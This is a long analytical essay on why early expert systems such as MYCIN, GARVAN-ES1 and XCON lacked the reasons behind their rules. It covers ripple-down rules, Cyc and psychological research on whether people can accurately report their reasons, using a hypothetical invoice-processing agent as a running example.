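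All the medical knowledge in this exchange came from the expert, who gave the right answer, judged each old rule, and supplied the new rule and its strength. TEIRESIAS checked whether the new rule was consistent, whether it resembled related rules and whether it corrected the result in this case. None of these checks shows that the rule is right for other patients. For example, the condition about the gut came from a pattern in the existing rules and a fact about one patient. Davis acknowledged that it was only a plausible guess and that the correct condition might be more general.

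TEIRESIAS also required the expert to explain why they had added the rule. Davis included this step because experts on the project had sometimes been astonished by an old rule that seemed to make very little sense. In the printed session, the expert wrote that the system had failed to realise it could conclude the category, and that this had let another rule draw a wrong conclusion. TEIRESIAS stored the explanation with the rule, along with the author, the date and the patient. The expert's explanation describes the fault in the program well, but it doesn't give the reason an infection of this kind points to Enterobacteriaceae. It wouldn't help a physician who later wondered whether the rule also held for bacteria that had entered through a wound.

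Davis argued persuasively for collecting knowledge this way. It is hopeless to ask an expert, "What should I know about the patient?" Experts can answer much more easily when they see a particular mistake, the facts of the case and every rule the program used, and only have to supply the knowledge the program lacks. Davis thought this could draw out rules that the expert had never stated before.

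The session is weak evidence that it did, though. Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule from MYCIN, so he knew that a single rule was missing, and the expert is named in the log as "Dr. Davis". The session shows how the program worked but doesn't test how well a physician could use it. Davis recommended the method for the later stages of building a system, when only one or a few rules are missing, and warned that TEIRESIAS could persist in a wrong direction if the existing rules were a poor guide to new ones.

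### The reason behind the tetracycline rule

MYCIN's rules faced a harder test in GUIDON, a program that used them to tutor medical students on the theory that rules taken from experts would make sense to learners. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) describes why this largely failed. Its main example is a simple rule: if the patient is less than eight years old, don't prescribe tetracycline.

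The argument against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a young patient is that it binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, which is an undesirable change in the body. The rule includes only the patient's age and the advice not to prescribe. For most children, leaving out the steps in between does no harm, because another antibiotic is available and those steps never change.

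Suppose a child has a potentially fatal infection and needs tetracycline. A physician who knows that the drug can stain children's teeth can decide that this matters less than the child's life, and prescribe it. MYCIN couldn't make that judgement because its rule didn't include the harm or its severity. The rule would have been the same if the drug had been lethal to children. A programmer could have added an exception for life-threatening infections, but someone would have had to foresee it, along with the exceptions to every other rule.

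The missing reason also makes the rule hard to check. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in April 1975 about why this rule was so difficult to understand, and there he gives the age limit as seven. A reader can find out whether seven or eight is right by looking up when the teeth finish forming, but only if they know that teeth are the reason for the rule.

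The tetracycline rule was typical of MYCIN's rules. Wallis and Shortliffe noted that the rules were largely designed for efficiency and often left out mechanisms that the experts knew. For example, a rule that paired carbenicillin with another type of antibiotic didn't include the fact that the two reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

When MYCIN requested a fact, the user could enter "why" to see the rule that used it. For a question about steroids, the user could learn that, in a patient with bacterial meningitis, steroid use is evidence for certain bacteria, but not why it is evidence. Steroids weaken the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body cause an infection, but no one had put that explanation into the program.

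### What students could not learn from the rules

Clancey found that students lacked more than justifications. Another rule linked alcoholism to particular bacteria, but required the patient to be over 17. Its writers assumed that children aren't alcoholics, and added the age condition so MYCIN could skip the question for them. Age wasn't evidence about the bacteria, but the condition looked the same in the program as those that were medical evidence, so students couldn't tell the difference.

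The order of MYCIN's questions was misleading too. The people who wrote the rules sometimes arranged the conditions within a rule so that MYCIN would establish that the patient had an infection before considering which one. But MYCIN tried the rules in the order people had entered them. A student who imitated its questioning would have copied this arbitrary order along with the sound diagnostic plan.

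Even the certainty factors in rules about causes generally combined the probability of a disease with the harm of overlooking it. A physician might give a rare infection a fairly high number because missing it would be disastrous. Someone who later saw 0.4 in a rule couldn't tell how much of it came from evidence and how much from caution.

Clancey's group reorganised the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, to recover what was missing, which took many hours of consultation with the original authors. When asked to justify rules that they believed and followed, physicians very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Clancey thought that experts skip these steps because the steps have the same result in every ordinary case.

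Persistent questioning sometimes drew out the reasons behind a rule. One rule was a hard-to-read table that turned five ranges of protein in the spinal fluid into certainty factors for four kinds of meningitis. An expert reduced it to a sentence: low protein suggests a virus, while high protein suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. Pressed further, the expert explained that low protein suggests an acute process and high protein a severe or long one, and then that an infection of the membranes around the brain stimulates protein production. The table contained none of these explanations, and the expert gave the last one only after several rounds of questions.

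An explanation can also be useful without being true. Medical students have long learned that "bacteria eat glucose", which helps them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the explanation, but students who believe it still read the test correctly.

Clancey acknowledged that MYCIN solved problems well without reasoning from causes. He thought physicians also diagnose mostly by quick associations, and turn to causes when a finding is unusual or to check that a diagnosis makes sense. His evidence is therefore strongest for unusual cases, such as the child who needs tetracycline or an outbreak outside a disease's usual region.

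### Five years of maintaining a thyroid program

Researchers at the Garvan Institute in Sydney built GARVAN-ES1 to add clinical comments to the thyroid test results that a laboratory sent to general practitioners. Unlike MYCIN, which was a research project, it had to work every day. According to Richards, it was among the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use, and it kept being changed from 1984 until at least 1989. By the time it had about 650 rules covering some sixty diagnoses, its maintainers could add only about two rules a day. The work grew harder as the system improved because any new rule might change conclusions that had been right.

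*Thyroid Hormone Rules* (1989), a rule file that apparently comes from this system, contains five rules with the note "possibly wrong see ken". The file doesn't explain the reasons for those rules, so maintainers who needed them evidently had to ask Ken.

Another rule in the file marks every patient over 70 as sick. This affects how the program interprets low thyroid hormones, which can result from an illness elsewhere in the body even when the thyroid is healthy. If two patients aged 69 and 71 have the same low results and no clinical notes, then under the rules as written both reports attribute the results to illness elsewhere, but only the younger patient's report adds that a second type of thyroid failure is possible though unlikely. The expert may have assumed that most people over 70 who have a thyroid test are ill with something else. That would be sensible in a hospital but much less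 so in a programme that screens healthy pensioners. The rule doesn't include the reason for the age limit, so a maintainer who wanted to adapt it would have to guess.

Compton and Jansen attributed these maintenance problems to the way experts give their knowledge. In their view, experts justify why a decision is correct but never report how they reached it. The justification depends heavily on the situation in which somebody asks for it. It is accurate and adequate there, but causes problems when an engineer turns it into a rule that applies everywhere. For example, an expert who says "this is a frog because it croaks" may only be distinguishing it from a leopard.

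### One correction with ripple-down rules

Their remedy was ripple-down rules, a method in which the expert corrects the program one case at a time and each correction applies only where the mistake occurred. Richards illustrates it with animals:

1. The program has two rules. It concludes "frog" if the animal croaks. If the animal doesn't croak but has black spots, it concludes "leopard". With each rule it has stored the case that led the expert to add it.
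2. A new animal croaks, has black spots and short back legs, and breeds in water. The first rule applies, so the program concludes "frog".
3. The expert rejects this and gives the right conclusion, "toad".
4. The program retrieves the frog that it stored with the first rule. Both animals croak and breed in water, but only the new one has black spots and short back legs in its description.
5. Suppose the expert picks the short back legs. The program attaches an exception to the frog rule: if an animal croaks and has short back legs, it is a toad. It stores the toad with the exception.

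The program still classifies the original frog as a frog, because the exception doesn't cover it. The exception doesn't affect leopards either, because the program checks it only for animals it would otherwise have classified as frogs. The expert never has to review the whole set of rules, and in the purest versions of the method nobody deletes or rewrites an old rule.

The expert in this example could also have picked the black spots. The program would have accepted them because they separate the toad from the stored frog just as well. It would then have classified the next spotted frog as a toad, and the expert would have had to correct it again. The comparison with the stored case preserves an earlier conclusion, but it doesn't test whether the chosen feature is the expert's reason. The theory of discriminative feedback limited the number of mistakes by assuming that the teacher's features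 separate whole groups of cases, whereas a pathologist who adds a rule here only has to separate two cases.

In practice, experts seem to choose fairly well. Richards reports that in empirical and simulation studies of a later version of the method, experts usually arrived at a sufficiently precise rule after two or three cases. Unlike MYCIN's rules, the stored cases also preserve evidence of why a rule was written. Someone puzzled by an old rule can look at the patient who prompted it and the patient it had to be distinguished from, and may be able to work out the reason.

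### The record in pathology laboratories

The Garvan group first tried the method on its own system. In the rebuilt version, about 550 simpler rules replaced the original 650, and the developers could add about ten rules an hour instead of two a day.

The next system, PEIRS, commented on a much wider range of laboratory tests at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a survey of systems in routine use, it ended up with about 2,000 rules. A trainee pathologist built them, all but about 200 after the system went into use. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the laboratory's roughly 500 daily reports, and a pathologist checked the comments. It went out of use because the hospital bought a new information system that couldn't exchange cases with it.

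Members of the group then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems to sell the method to laboratories. Its customers use more than 800 sets of rules, the largest of which has about 16,000 rules. Pathologists build the sets themselves after a few days of training, and adding a rule takes a median of a minute or two. One set grew to 3,000 rules over eight years, and its pathologists spent less than a hundred hours in total adding them, about 28 in the first year and about ten or less in each later year. Richards also reports that the time per rule doesn't increase, even when there are thousands of rules.

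The accuracy of the comments is harder to judge. More than 80 per cent of the company's patient-specific reports go out without a person checking them, and laboratories set the level of checking themselves. This suggests that pathologists trust the system, but it doesn't show how often the comments are wrong, since mistakes in unchecked reports can go unnoticed. The usage figures come from the company's website, and Paul Compton, who developed the method with Jansen and others, owns a small share of the company.

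One research version was designed to warn pathologists about cases that needed checking. Richards describes a program that kept a profile of the features that had appeared with each conclusion and gave a warning when a new case fell outside it. The program needed additional knowledge to avoid pointless checks, such as whether a male patient was ovulating.

The best sign that such rules can capture something of the expert's reason comes from outside medicine. Researchers at IBM used ripple-down rules to clean up Indian street addresses and compared them with a commercial tool and two statistical methods. All performed similarly on addresses from the region that supplied the training data, but the ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from all of India. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* suggests that the people who wrote the rules understood what an address should look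 like, whereas the other methods had learned the statistics of one region. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers also added some initial rules without waiting for cases and gave the program dictionaries to match words against, so the result can't be credited to case-by-case correction alone.

### Justifying a decision and reporting it

Compton's *Ripple Down Rules* makes the strongest version of the claim behind the method, which is that experts can never explain how they reach a conclusion and can only justify that it is correct in a particular context. Clancey's physicians are good evidence for a weaker version. They followed rules they couldn't justify, and when they did find a justification, they seemed to be composing it on the spot.

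But "never" goes too far. The physician who ruled out lung cancer in a 17-year-old may well have been reporting the thought that decided the matter. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* says pathologists write rules quickly because, by the time they decide to add one, they have already spotted the features that make it necessary. If so, their choice of features is at least partly a report of what they noticed. One could test this by changing only the feature the expert named and asking for a new decision. If the conclusion stays the same, the feature wasn't the reason, or at least not all of it. None of these case reports describes such a test.

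The claim that justifications depend on context has better support, since it explains why the GARVAN-ES1 rules caused trouble when the program applied them to new cases. But Compton and Jansen based it on the maintenance of a single system, and the success of ripple-down rules doesn't prove it. The method confines each new rule to the cases that an old rule got wrong, which keeps new rules from interfering with old ones. That would make maintenance faster even if experts could report their reasoning perfectly.

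Even if the strong claim is true, a correction could still convey a reason, because a reason doesn't have to be a record of what went through the expert's mind. A physician can avoid giving children tetracycline for years without thinking about the fact that it stains their teeth, but that harm is still what should decide whether a dying child gets the drug. By 1993, Clancey no longer regarded such explanations as objective proof that a rule was correct. He called them design rationales, constructed after the event, which help later readers interpret why somebody wrote a rule and improve it. Nirenburg and colleagues similarly call their account of how a language model proposes new concepts a rational reconstruction. They don't claim that it mirrors what the model computes, but they plan to use it to write procedures that people can inspect.

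Ripple-down rules work without such a rationale. If MYCIN had used them, its first patient to need tetracycline despite the rule would have received the wrong advice. A physician who noticed could have picked "life-threatening infection" as the difference and added the exception in a minute or two, and the program would have given the right advice for the next such child. But it still would have contained nothing about teeth, and a physician would have had to notice another mistake before it could handle a different kind of exception.

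## Field experience with expert systems outside their original domain

The child who needed tetracycline had a bacterial infection, the kind of case MYCIN was built for. Expert systems gave stranger answers to cases their builders had never planned for. In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, a talk from about 1986, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat said MYCIN could tell five kinds of meningitis apart better than most experts. But he added that if someone asked it for help with a broken bicycle, it would name the kind of meningitis the bicycle most likely had.

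Builders called expert systems brittle. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) uses a definition of brittleness from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research: expert systems are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind, and they usually don't recognise their own limits.

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, a 1987 paper by Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, describes expert systems as having a high plateau of competence with a sudden drop at the edge. People are competent over a wider range, and their performance declines more gradually outside it, because they can fall back on more general knowledge. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can use general electronics, look for the electrical equivalent of a leaking pipe, or turn the circuit off and on a few times. A program that diagnoses skin diseases has no general knowledge to fall back on, so it might diagnose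 measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body.

*Expert Systems and Mathematical Logic* (McCarthy, 1989) describes how MYCIN handled cholera. If a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were up.

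An expert system's competence ends where the experts' corrections stopped. Lenat and Feigenbaum write that such corrections supplied most of a system's rules, and that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks. The rules therefore covered the kinds of cases on which an expert had seen the program fail. They did not cover cases such as a dermatology program examining a car, which no dermatologist had seen it do.

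### Three causes of the same wrong answer

Suppose the invoice agent has learned to hold anything without a purchase order. A supplier sends a credit note, which states that the supplier owes the company money, and the agent holds that too. The agent may lack the information that credit notes reduce what the company owes. It may have the rule without the reason for it, which is that a purchase order proves somebody authorised the spending. Or it may be unable to recognise that a credit note isn't an invoice and that the rule was never meant to cover it.

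Some of the remedies cover more cases than others. The fact about credit notes helps only with credit notes. A check on the type of document would also catch tax demands and misdirected letters, but it would send all three back to the supervisor. An agent that knew the reason and a little accounting could process the credit note itself. It could also pay an ordinary invoice whose order had gone missing if a director had approved the purchase by email.

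The cholera example is mainly a case of missing facts. According to McCarthy, MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. It could not represent doctors, hospitals, illness or death, and it did not predict what a treatment would do to the patient. Adding one more fact would not have been enough, because MYCIN had no way to represent that cholera kills through fluid loss while the antibiotic is still working.

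The interview rule in the paper by Lenat and colleagues is a clearer case of a missing reason. If a doctor asks a patient "Do you have X?" and the patient says yes, the program concludes that the patient has X. This fails when a patient lies, perhaps about insanity in the family. The maintainer then has to add an exception listing the things patients might lie about, such as illegal drugs or country of birth. The list will have gaps, and it will go out of date as people become embarrassed about different things. Doctors believe patients because patients usually know their own condition and want the doctor to know it too, but the rule doesn't include this reason. Someone who understands it can spot a doubtful answer on a subject that isn't on the list.

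Recognising an unsuitable case is a separate ability. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that builders concentrated on a single task, often without stating the limits of the system's knowledge. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper on Lenat's work, goes further and denies that expert systems have any understanding of what they are for. MYCIN did have a crude safeguard. If a user entered an unfamiliar name, such as that of the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, which was identified too late to be included, the program replied "unrecognized response", which at least prevented bad advice. The safeguard did not catch cholera, presumably because the name was on MYCIN's list.

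McCarthy compared expert systems with the mathematical search plans that Allied aircraft used against German submarines in the Second World War. If the Germans had put out decoys, the pilots would have noticed and adjusted, but the plan could not have changed until the analysts built a new model.

An absurd answer rarely shows by itself what caused it. The program would not have diagnosed the car with measles if it had contained the fact that inanimate objects don't get diseases, if its rules had included the biology of a rash, or if it had first asked whether the patient was a person. The diagnosis is good evidence that the program was brittle, but not that it lacked experts' reasons in particular.

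### Cyc and the exceptions nobody entered

Lenat's group in Austin, Texas, started the Cyc project to give programs the general knowledge that people who write specialist rules take for granted. The group planned to enter by hand facts that encyclopedia writers assume their readers already know, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. In a talk, Lenat estimated that this would require about half a million facts and about 250 person-years of work over a decade.

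The argument for the project rests on what Lenat and colleagues called a knowledge illusion. The interview rule seems sensible to people because they know what doctors, patients and questions are, but the program uses these words only as labels. It would work the same way if the rule read "if F083(A, B, C) gives D, conclude F002(B, C)."

Under their proposal, Cyc would ask the expert to explain each term by pointing to a concept it already contained. The expert would say that asking something in an interview is a kind of querying. Cyc already classed querying as two-way communication, which also involves remembering. It stored conditions for each of these actions: a listener has to understand the message, a speaker has to want to pass it on, and a memory has to be accurate. To find out how the interview rule could fail, Cyc would collect the conditions for every action involved and negate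 each one:

ways to fail = {not *c* : *c* is a condition of some action in the interview}.

"The patient wants to tell the doctor the true answer" thus becomes the exception "the patient didn't want to tell the doctor the true answer". The example produces six exceptions, including that the patient misunderstood the question, that the patient misremembered the answer and that the doctor misunderstood the reply. Cyc could also mark as unlikely the exception that the doctor hadn't really wanted to ask the question, because doctors are there to provide patients with a service.

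This is the best argument in the early literature for giving a program the reasons behind its rules. The possibility of lying follows from the general account of communication, before any patient has lied or any expert has corrected the result. But this is a single worked example, and it recovers a reason every adult knows. Lenat remarked that the exception has nothing to do with medical diagnosis as such, and gave that as one reason the expert left it out. General knowledge about conversation would not reveal a specialist's reason, such as the fact that tetracycline stains teeth. The list of exceptions also doesn't show whether a particular patient is lying, or about what.

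Lenat worked on Cyc for about forty years, but it never became the general cure for brittleness he had hoped for. Language models have since learned much of this everyday knowledge from text, so an invoice agent built on one probably knows what a credit note is. But general knowledge doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour in a new setting. For example, developers have seen safety training on chat fail to carry over to tool use.

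### XCON and a changing product line

XCON, also known as R1, had a different problem because its domain kept changing. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, built its VAX machines to each customer's requirements. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, the company first tried and failed to write a conventional program to work out the specifications, then invited the researcher John McDermott to build an AI system. His program started from the characteristics the customer wanted and applied if-then rules to assemble the full specification. Mistakes were expensive. Course notes from the University of Auckland describe installations of other makers' computers that were delayed for weeks because nobody had ordered the right cables.

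By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent. If accuracy means the share of orders without a mistake, between 1,600 and 4,000 orders had at least one. Middlesex University puts the savings at $25 million a year. The Auckland notes report that the company claimed about $40 million, and that the system cost many millions to develop. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but the system was a commercial success on either figure.

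XCON also took a great deal of work to maintain. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that it had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. Working at their usual pace, the thyroid program's maintainers would have needed more than six years to make one year's changes to XCON. The comparison is rough, since many of XCON's changes may have been as small as a new part number, but it gives an idea of the staff such a system needs.

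Soloway and colleagues describe XCON's performance as satisfactory and its maintenance as increasingly difficult. New products would have forced changes however well the builders had recorded their reasons, but recorded reasons could have reduced the work each change took. One of XCON's rules helped decide whether a particular disc could go into a cabinet. Suppose a similar rule forbids a disc in a certain cabinet. The cabinet might be too small, its power supply too weak or its cables too short, or the disc might run too hot. When the company brings out a cabinet with a stronger power supply, a maintainer who knows that power was the problem can drop the restriction at once. A maintainer who sees only the rule has to find the engineer who wrote it or test the combination again.

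Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it. Middlesex University attributes the need for expensive rewriting to the weaknesses of simple if-then rules. While Digital was still writing the new version, Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier it might be to maintain, so they could not draw on years of use.

### What became of the early commercial systems

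Famous systems such as XCON are a poor guide to the rest. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, took a more representative group from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications and traced them by telephone. Over the five years to 1992, most of these systems fell into disuse or their owners abandoned them, while about a third continued to thrive. The industry as a whole also disappointed investors, with a market about a tenth of the $4 billion that forecasters had predicted.

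Gill attributed most of the losses to management rather than to technical or economic failure. Five issues stood out: fitting the system into the company's business and computing strategy, understanding the task, recognising legal implications, dealing with users' concerns and expectations, and managing the developers and their responsibilities. Only understanding the task, which is partly technical, directly concerns the knowledge in the system; the other four are organisational.

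Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry commentator's recollections, puts more of the blame on the technology. It cites the difficulty of maintaining rules, the inability to learn from data, and the assumption that experts already had the required rules in their heads. Recollections are weaker evidence than a survey of what happened to the systems, but the last complaint fits the physicians Clancey described, who followed rules they couldn't justify.

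The two accounts may also overlap. Suppose the only person who understands a company's rules resigns, and the remaining colleagues are afraid to change anything. A manager describing this by telephone would correctly call it a staffing problem, but the system might have survived if the rules had included their reasons. The thyroid file's note "possibly wrong see ken" is useful only while Ken works there. Gill's findings count against the idea that most systems fell out of use because they gave bad answers, but they don't show how many fell out of use because no remaining employee could explain why the answers were good.

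### The defence that the work was narrow

Defenders of expert systems can reply that the systems weren't designed to examine cars. Within its intended use, MYCIN scored better than medical students and practising physicians, and as well as specialists in bacterial disease. XCON paid for itself. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, many of which had cut tasks from days to hours, minutes or seconds. The survey can't be used to estimate a success rate, because people rarely publish papers about systems they have switched off, but it shows that narrow rules were often worth having.

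The reply is right about the car and the bicycle. The knowledge engineers had never asked the experts about either, so the absurd answers don't show that the engineers failed to get what they asked for. The reply is much less convincing about patients who lie in an ordinary medical interview, or about a new cabinet from the same manufacturer. Those cases fall within the system's task, and the expert knew something that would have decided them but was missing from the rule.

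Narrow systems also depend on someone to keep them within their domain. McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as the user had some and understood the program's limitations. A physician would know that cholera patients need fluids and would look elsewhere for how to provide them. McCarthy asked experts in the area whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors for use on their microcomputers. Some would have allowed it if someone kept the program up to date with new bacteria and drugs. Others thought it was far from usable outside experiments because it couldn't detect when a case exceeded its limitations. The company with the invoice agent is in a worse position than those doctors, because nobody there looks at every invoice.

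### The comparison nobody made

None of these builders ran the comparison needed to measure the effect of the missing reasons. A team would have had to build the same system twice with the same experts, once with only the rules and once with the reasons included in a form the program could use. It would then have had to test both versions on new cases and have both maintained for several years.

The rebuilt systems come closest, but each rebuild changed several things at once. Clancey's group recovered the reasoning behind MYCIN's rules but also reorganised them. Digital moved XCON to a new language, and the Garvan group changed how experts added rules to the thyroid program. If a rebuilt system was easier to maintain, its tidier structure alone could explain why.

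Individual rules give firmer evidence. For the interview rule and the tetracycline rule, one can name the reason the builders left out and describe a case where that reason determines the right answer and the rule gets it wrong. These examples show that a rule can pass every test its builders run and still lack something the expert would have used. They don't show how common such rules were, because Lenat and Clancey picked them to illustrate the problem.

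Most of these programs also could not have used a reason if someone had written it down. The explanations that TEIRESIAS collected were only for people to read, and MYCIN would have given the same diagnoses without them.

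## Comparative studies of interviewing experts and observing them

Unlike MYCIN, a language model can use a written reason, so a supervisor's comment could help an invoice agent if the comment is true. Clancey and Compton had grounds to doubt that experts can give their real reasons, and psychologists have tested similar doubts on ordinary people. The psychologists' results bear on whether to ask experts for their reasons or infer them from what the experts do.

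### Reasons people give for their choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment disguised as a consumer survey. Interviewers in a shop asked 52 people which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. All four pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

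Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental process behind a choice. They argued that people explain a decision using a theory of what usually causes such decisions, much as an onlooker would. The explanation is correct if the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Someone who prefers a stocking because it is on the right may credit its softness instead, because position doesn't seem like a plausible reason.

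If they are correct, a comment on an invoice can be sincere, sensible and wrong. Suppose a supervisor holds an invoice because something about the supplier's name seems odd, but doesn't quite notice that this is why. The supervisor writes "No purchase order" because that is a typical reason to hold an invoice, and a colleague would find the comment convincing for the same reason. As the earlier calculation showed, a comment is weak evidence of the real reason if the supervisor would often write it whatever that reason was.

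Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said the swinging cord had helped. Maier had shown some people a useless hint first, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

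These results don't give an error rate for experts. Nisbett and Wilson wrote that they had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they were themselves poor at predicting which influences would matter. The stockings gave people no good reason to prefer any pair, whereas a supervisor who holds an invoice has usually seen something that prompted the decision. A critique, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argues that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective and that cues about what the experimenters expected could have shaped the participants' answers.

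### When a report is reliable

In the most influential reply, *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks and when. People can report what they paid attention to, as long as they still remember it. A few seconds of other mental work can erase short-term memory, and people retrieve only part of what reaches long-term memory. If they never paid attention to the information, they have to infer an answer when asked about it, theorising as Nisbett and Wilson described.

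Their model suggests that a report is most reliable under four conditions:

- The person speaks during the task or immediately after it.
- The person says what they are thinking, without having to explain or justify it.
- The question is about one particular case, not about how the person generally decides.
- The information had the person's attention in the first place.

Shoppers in the stocking experiment had to justify a choice, and they had probably never thought about position. The effect of position also appears only in a count of many shoppers' choices, which no single shopper could make from memory. Ericsson and Simon also noticed that the people in Maier's experiment who failed to mention the hint were those who described the solution as arriving in a single step.

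Reports can be very accurate when the conditions hold. An often-cited experiment by Verplanck and Oskamp had seemed to show the opposite. People sorted illustrated cards into two piles and stated the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put 71.8 per cent of the cards in the right pile but stated a correct or closely related rule only 48.4 per cent of the time. It looked as if they knew more than they could say. But a person who has no idea of the rule will still get half the cards right. If *p* is the proportion of cards for which people knew the answer, then

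*p* + (1 − *p*)/2 = 0.718,

which gives *p* = 0.436. People therefore stated a suitable rule about as often as they knew where the card belonged. Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment and found that people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Sorting cards by a simple rule is much easier to describe than judging invoices. Another experiment that Ericsson and Simon discuss is closer to the problem of comments, because it tested what a written rule conveys to someone else. People who were learning a concept wrote down their rule, in about eight words on average, and then sorted some test items. A week later they sorted the items again using only the written rule, and so did strangers who had not learned the concept. All the results were similar, but the original participants' second attempt was closer to the strangers' sorting than to their own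 first attempt. The written rules seem to have conveyed most of what the participants had used to sort the items, and after a week the participants had apparently forgotten some of what they hadn't written down.

Ericsson and Simon also explain why experts may find it particularly hard to report their reasoning. Practice makes a mental process faster but leaves fewer intermediate results in memory. They compare this to compiling a program, which makes it about ten times faster but less flexible and harder to inspect. A novice may therefore be able to report steps that an expert can't. In one study, people learned pairs of words with the help of a linking word, and those who practised for ten extra rounds were less likely to report having used the link. This explanation fits the case of the physicians who struggled to justify MYCIN's rules.

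A comment on a correction meets some of these conditions better than a general interview does. The supervisor can write it within seconds, and it is about one invoice. The supervisor has also just disagreed with the agent, so they may well have been paying attention to the deciding feature, which is less likely during the hundredth routine approval. But labelling the comment box "Why?" prompts the supervisor to give a justification, so "What did you notice?" would fit Ericsson and Simon's model better.

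Such a comment can still be incomplete. Ericsson and Simon cite a remark by the psychologist Karl Duncker that a record of someone's thinking is fairly reliable for what it includes but not for what it leaves out. If the supervisor writes "no purchase order", the agent has some evidence that the missing order mattered, but much less evidence that the new supplier didn't matter.

### Interviews about a past incident

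Firefighters can't comment on their own thoughts while trying to stop a fire from spreading. To study decisions made under pressure, interviewers can instead use the critical decision method, which Klein and colleagues described in 1989. *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) describes the method as reconstructing an expert's reasoning through interviews held after the event.

By Ericsson and Simon's standards, this has a clear advantage over asking an expert for general rules, because the questions are about a real event. Its main weakness is the delay between the incident and the interview. After several months, the expert may fill gaps in memory with whatever seems likely, possibly without either the expert or the interviewer noticing. The expert had to think about a difficult incident and so has some reasoning to remember, which means the method should be better at recovering the reasoning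 behind an unusual decision than the habits behind ordinary ones. A company could use it to ask a supervisor about a fraudulent invoice that nearly got through, but would learn less about why the supervisor never queries the electricity bill.

Zou and Xu report that most research on knowledge elicitation in the 1980s and 1990s compared the efficiency of techniques such as structured interviews, recordings of experts thinking aloud, and repertory grids, in which experts compare cases along dimensions they name themselves. Researchers usually treated differences between interviewers as noise. In a rare exception from 1994, Mykytyn and colleagues measured 26 skills of knowledge engineers and grouped them into five areas of competence. Efficiency is a limited guide here, because the extra rules a faster technique produces may be plausible theories rather than the reasons experts actually used.

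*Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) proposes interviewing engineers in the energy sector, recording them as they work through problems aloud, and using a language model to extract their criteria. The engineers would then approve each criterion. The system has no results yet. The engineers would catch misunderstandings, but they would also approve a plausible, mistaken reason if they sincerely believed it.

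### Soybean rules from an expert and from cases

A developer can also skip the explanation and learn from decisions alone. In an experiment first published in 1980, Michalski and Chilausky (1999) compared the two approaches for diagnosing soybean diseases. One set of rules came directly from an expert. A program derived the other by looking for conditions that distinguished diagnosed cases of each disease. The figures usually quoted are about 98 per cent correct for the program's rules and 72 per cent for the expert's.

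Researchers in machine learning took such results as a sign that experts are better at supplying good examples than at stating their knowledge as rules. That is a reasonable conclusion about diagnosing similar plants correctly, but the results don't show that the program learned the expert's reasons. A rule based on surface features could score just as well if the test cases came from the same fields and seasons as the training cases.

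The experiment is also hard to check. Marion Edwards could not reproduce the results for the expert's rules, even the simple ones, using the data in a public archive. Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, forwarded Edwards's notes to the archive and confirmed that its data differed from the original paper's. For example, the archive listed 144 plants that had fallen over despite having normal stems. Edwards concluded that someone had probably swapped "yes" and "no". The failed reproduction is therefore evidence against the archive's copy of the data rather than the 1980 result.

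In Edwards's own analysis of the corrected data, the expert's rules identified the right disease in 83 per cent of cases, averaged across 15 diseases. But they named more than two diseases per plant on average, and more than eight for one kind of root rot. Such rules score well if the right disease only has to be among those named, and much worse if it has to be the only one.

The two sets of rules contradicted each other on the disease phyllosticta leaf spot. The expert's rule required at least normal rainfall, while the program's rule required normal rainfall or less. Both rules allowed normal rainfall, so only cases from wet or dry years could show which was right. The archive contained ten cases, four with low rainfall and six with normal. A separate file from Michalski contained nine cases with normal rainfall and eight with high.

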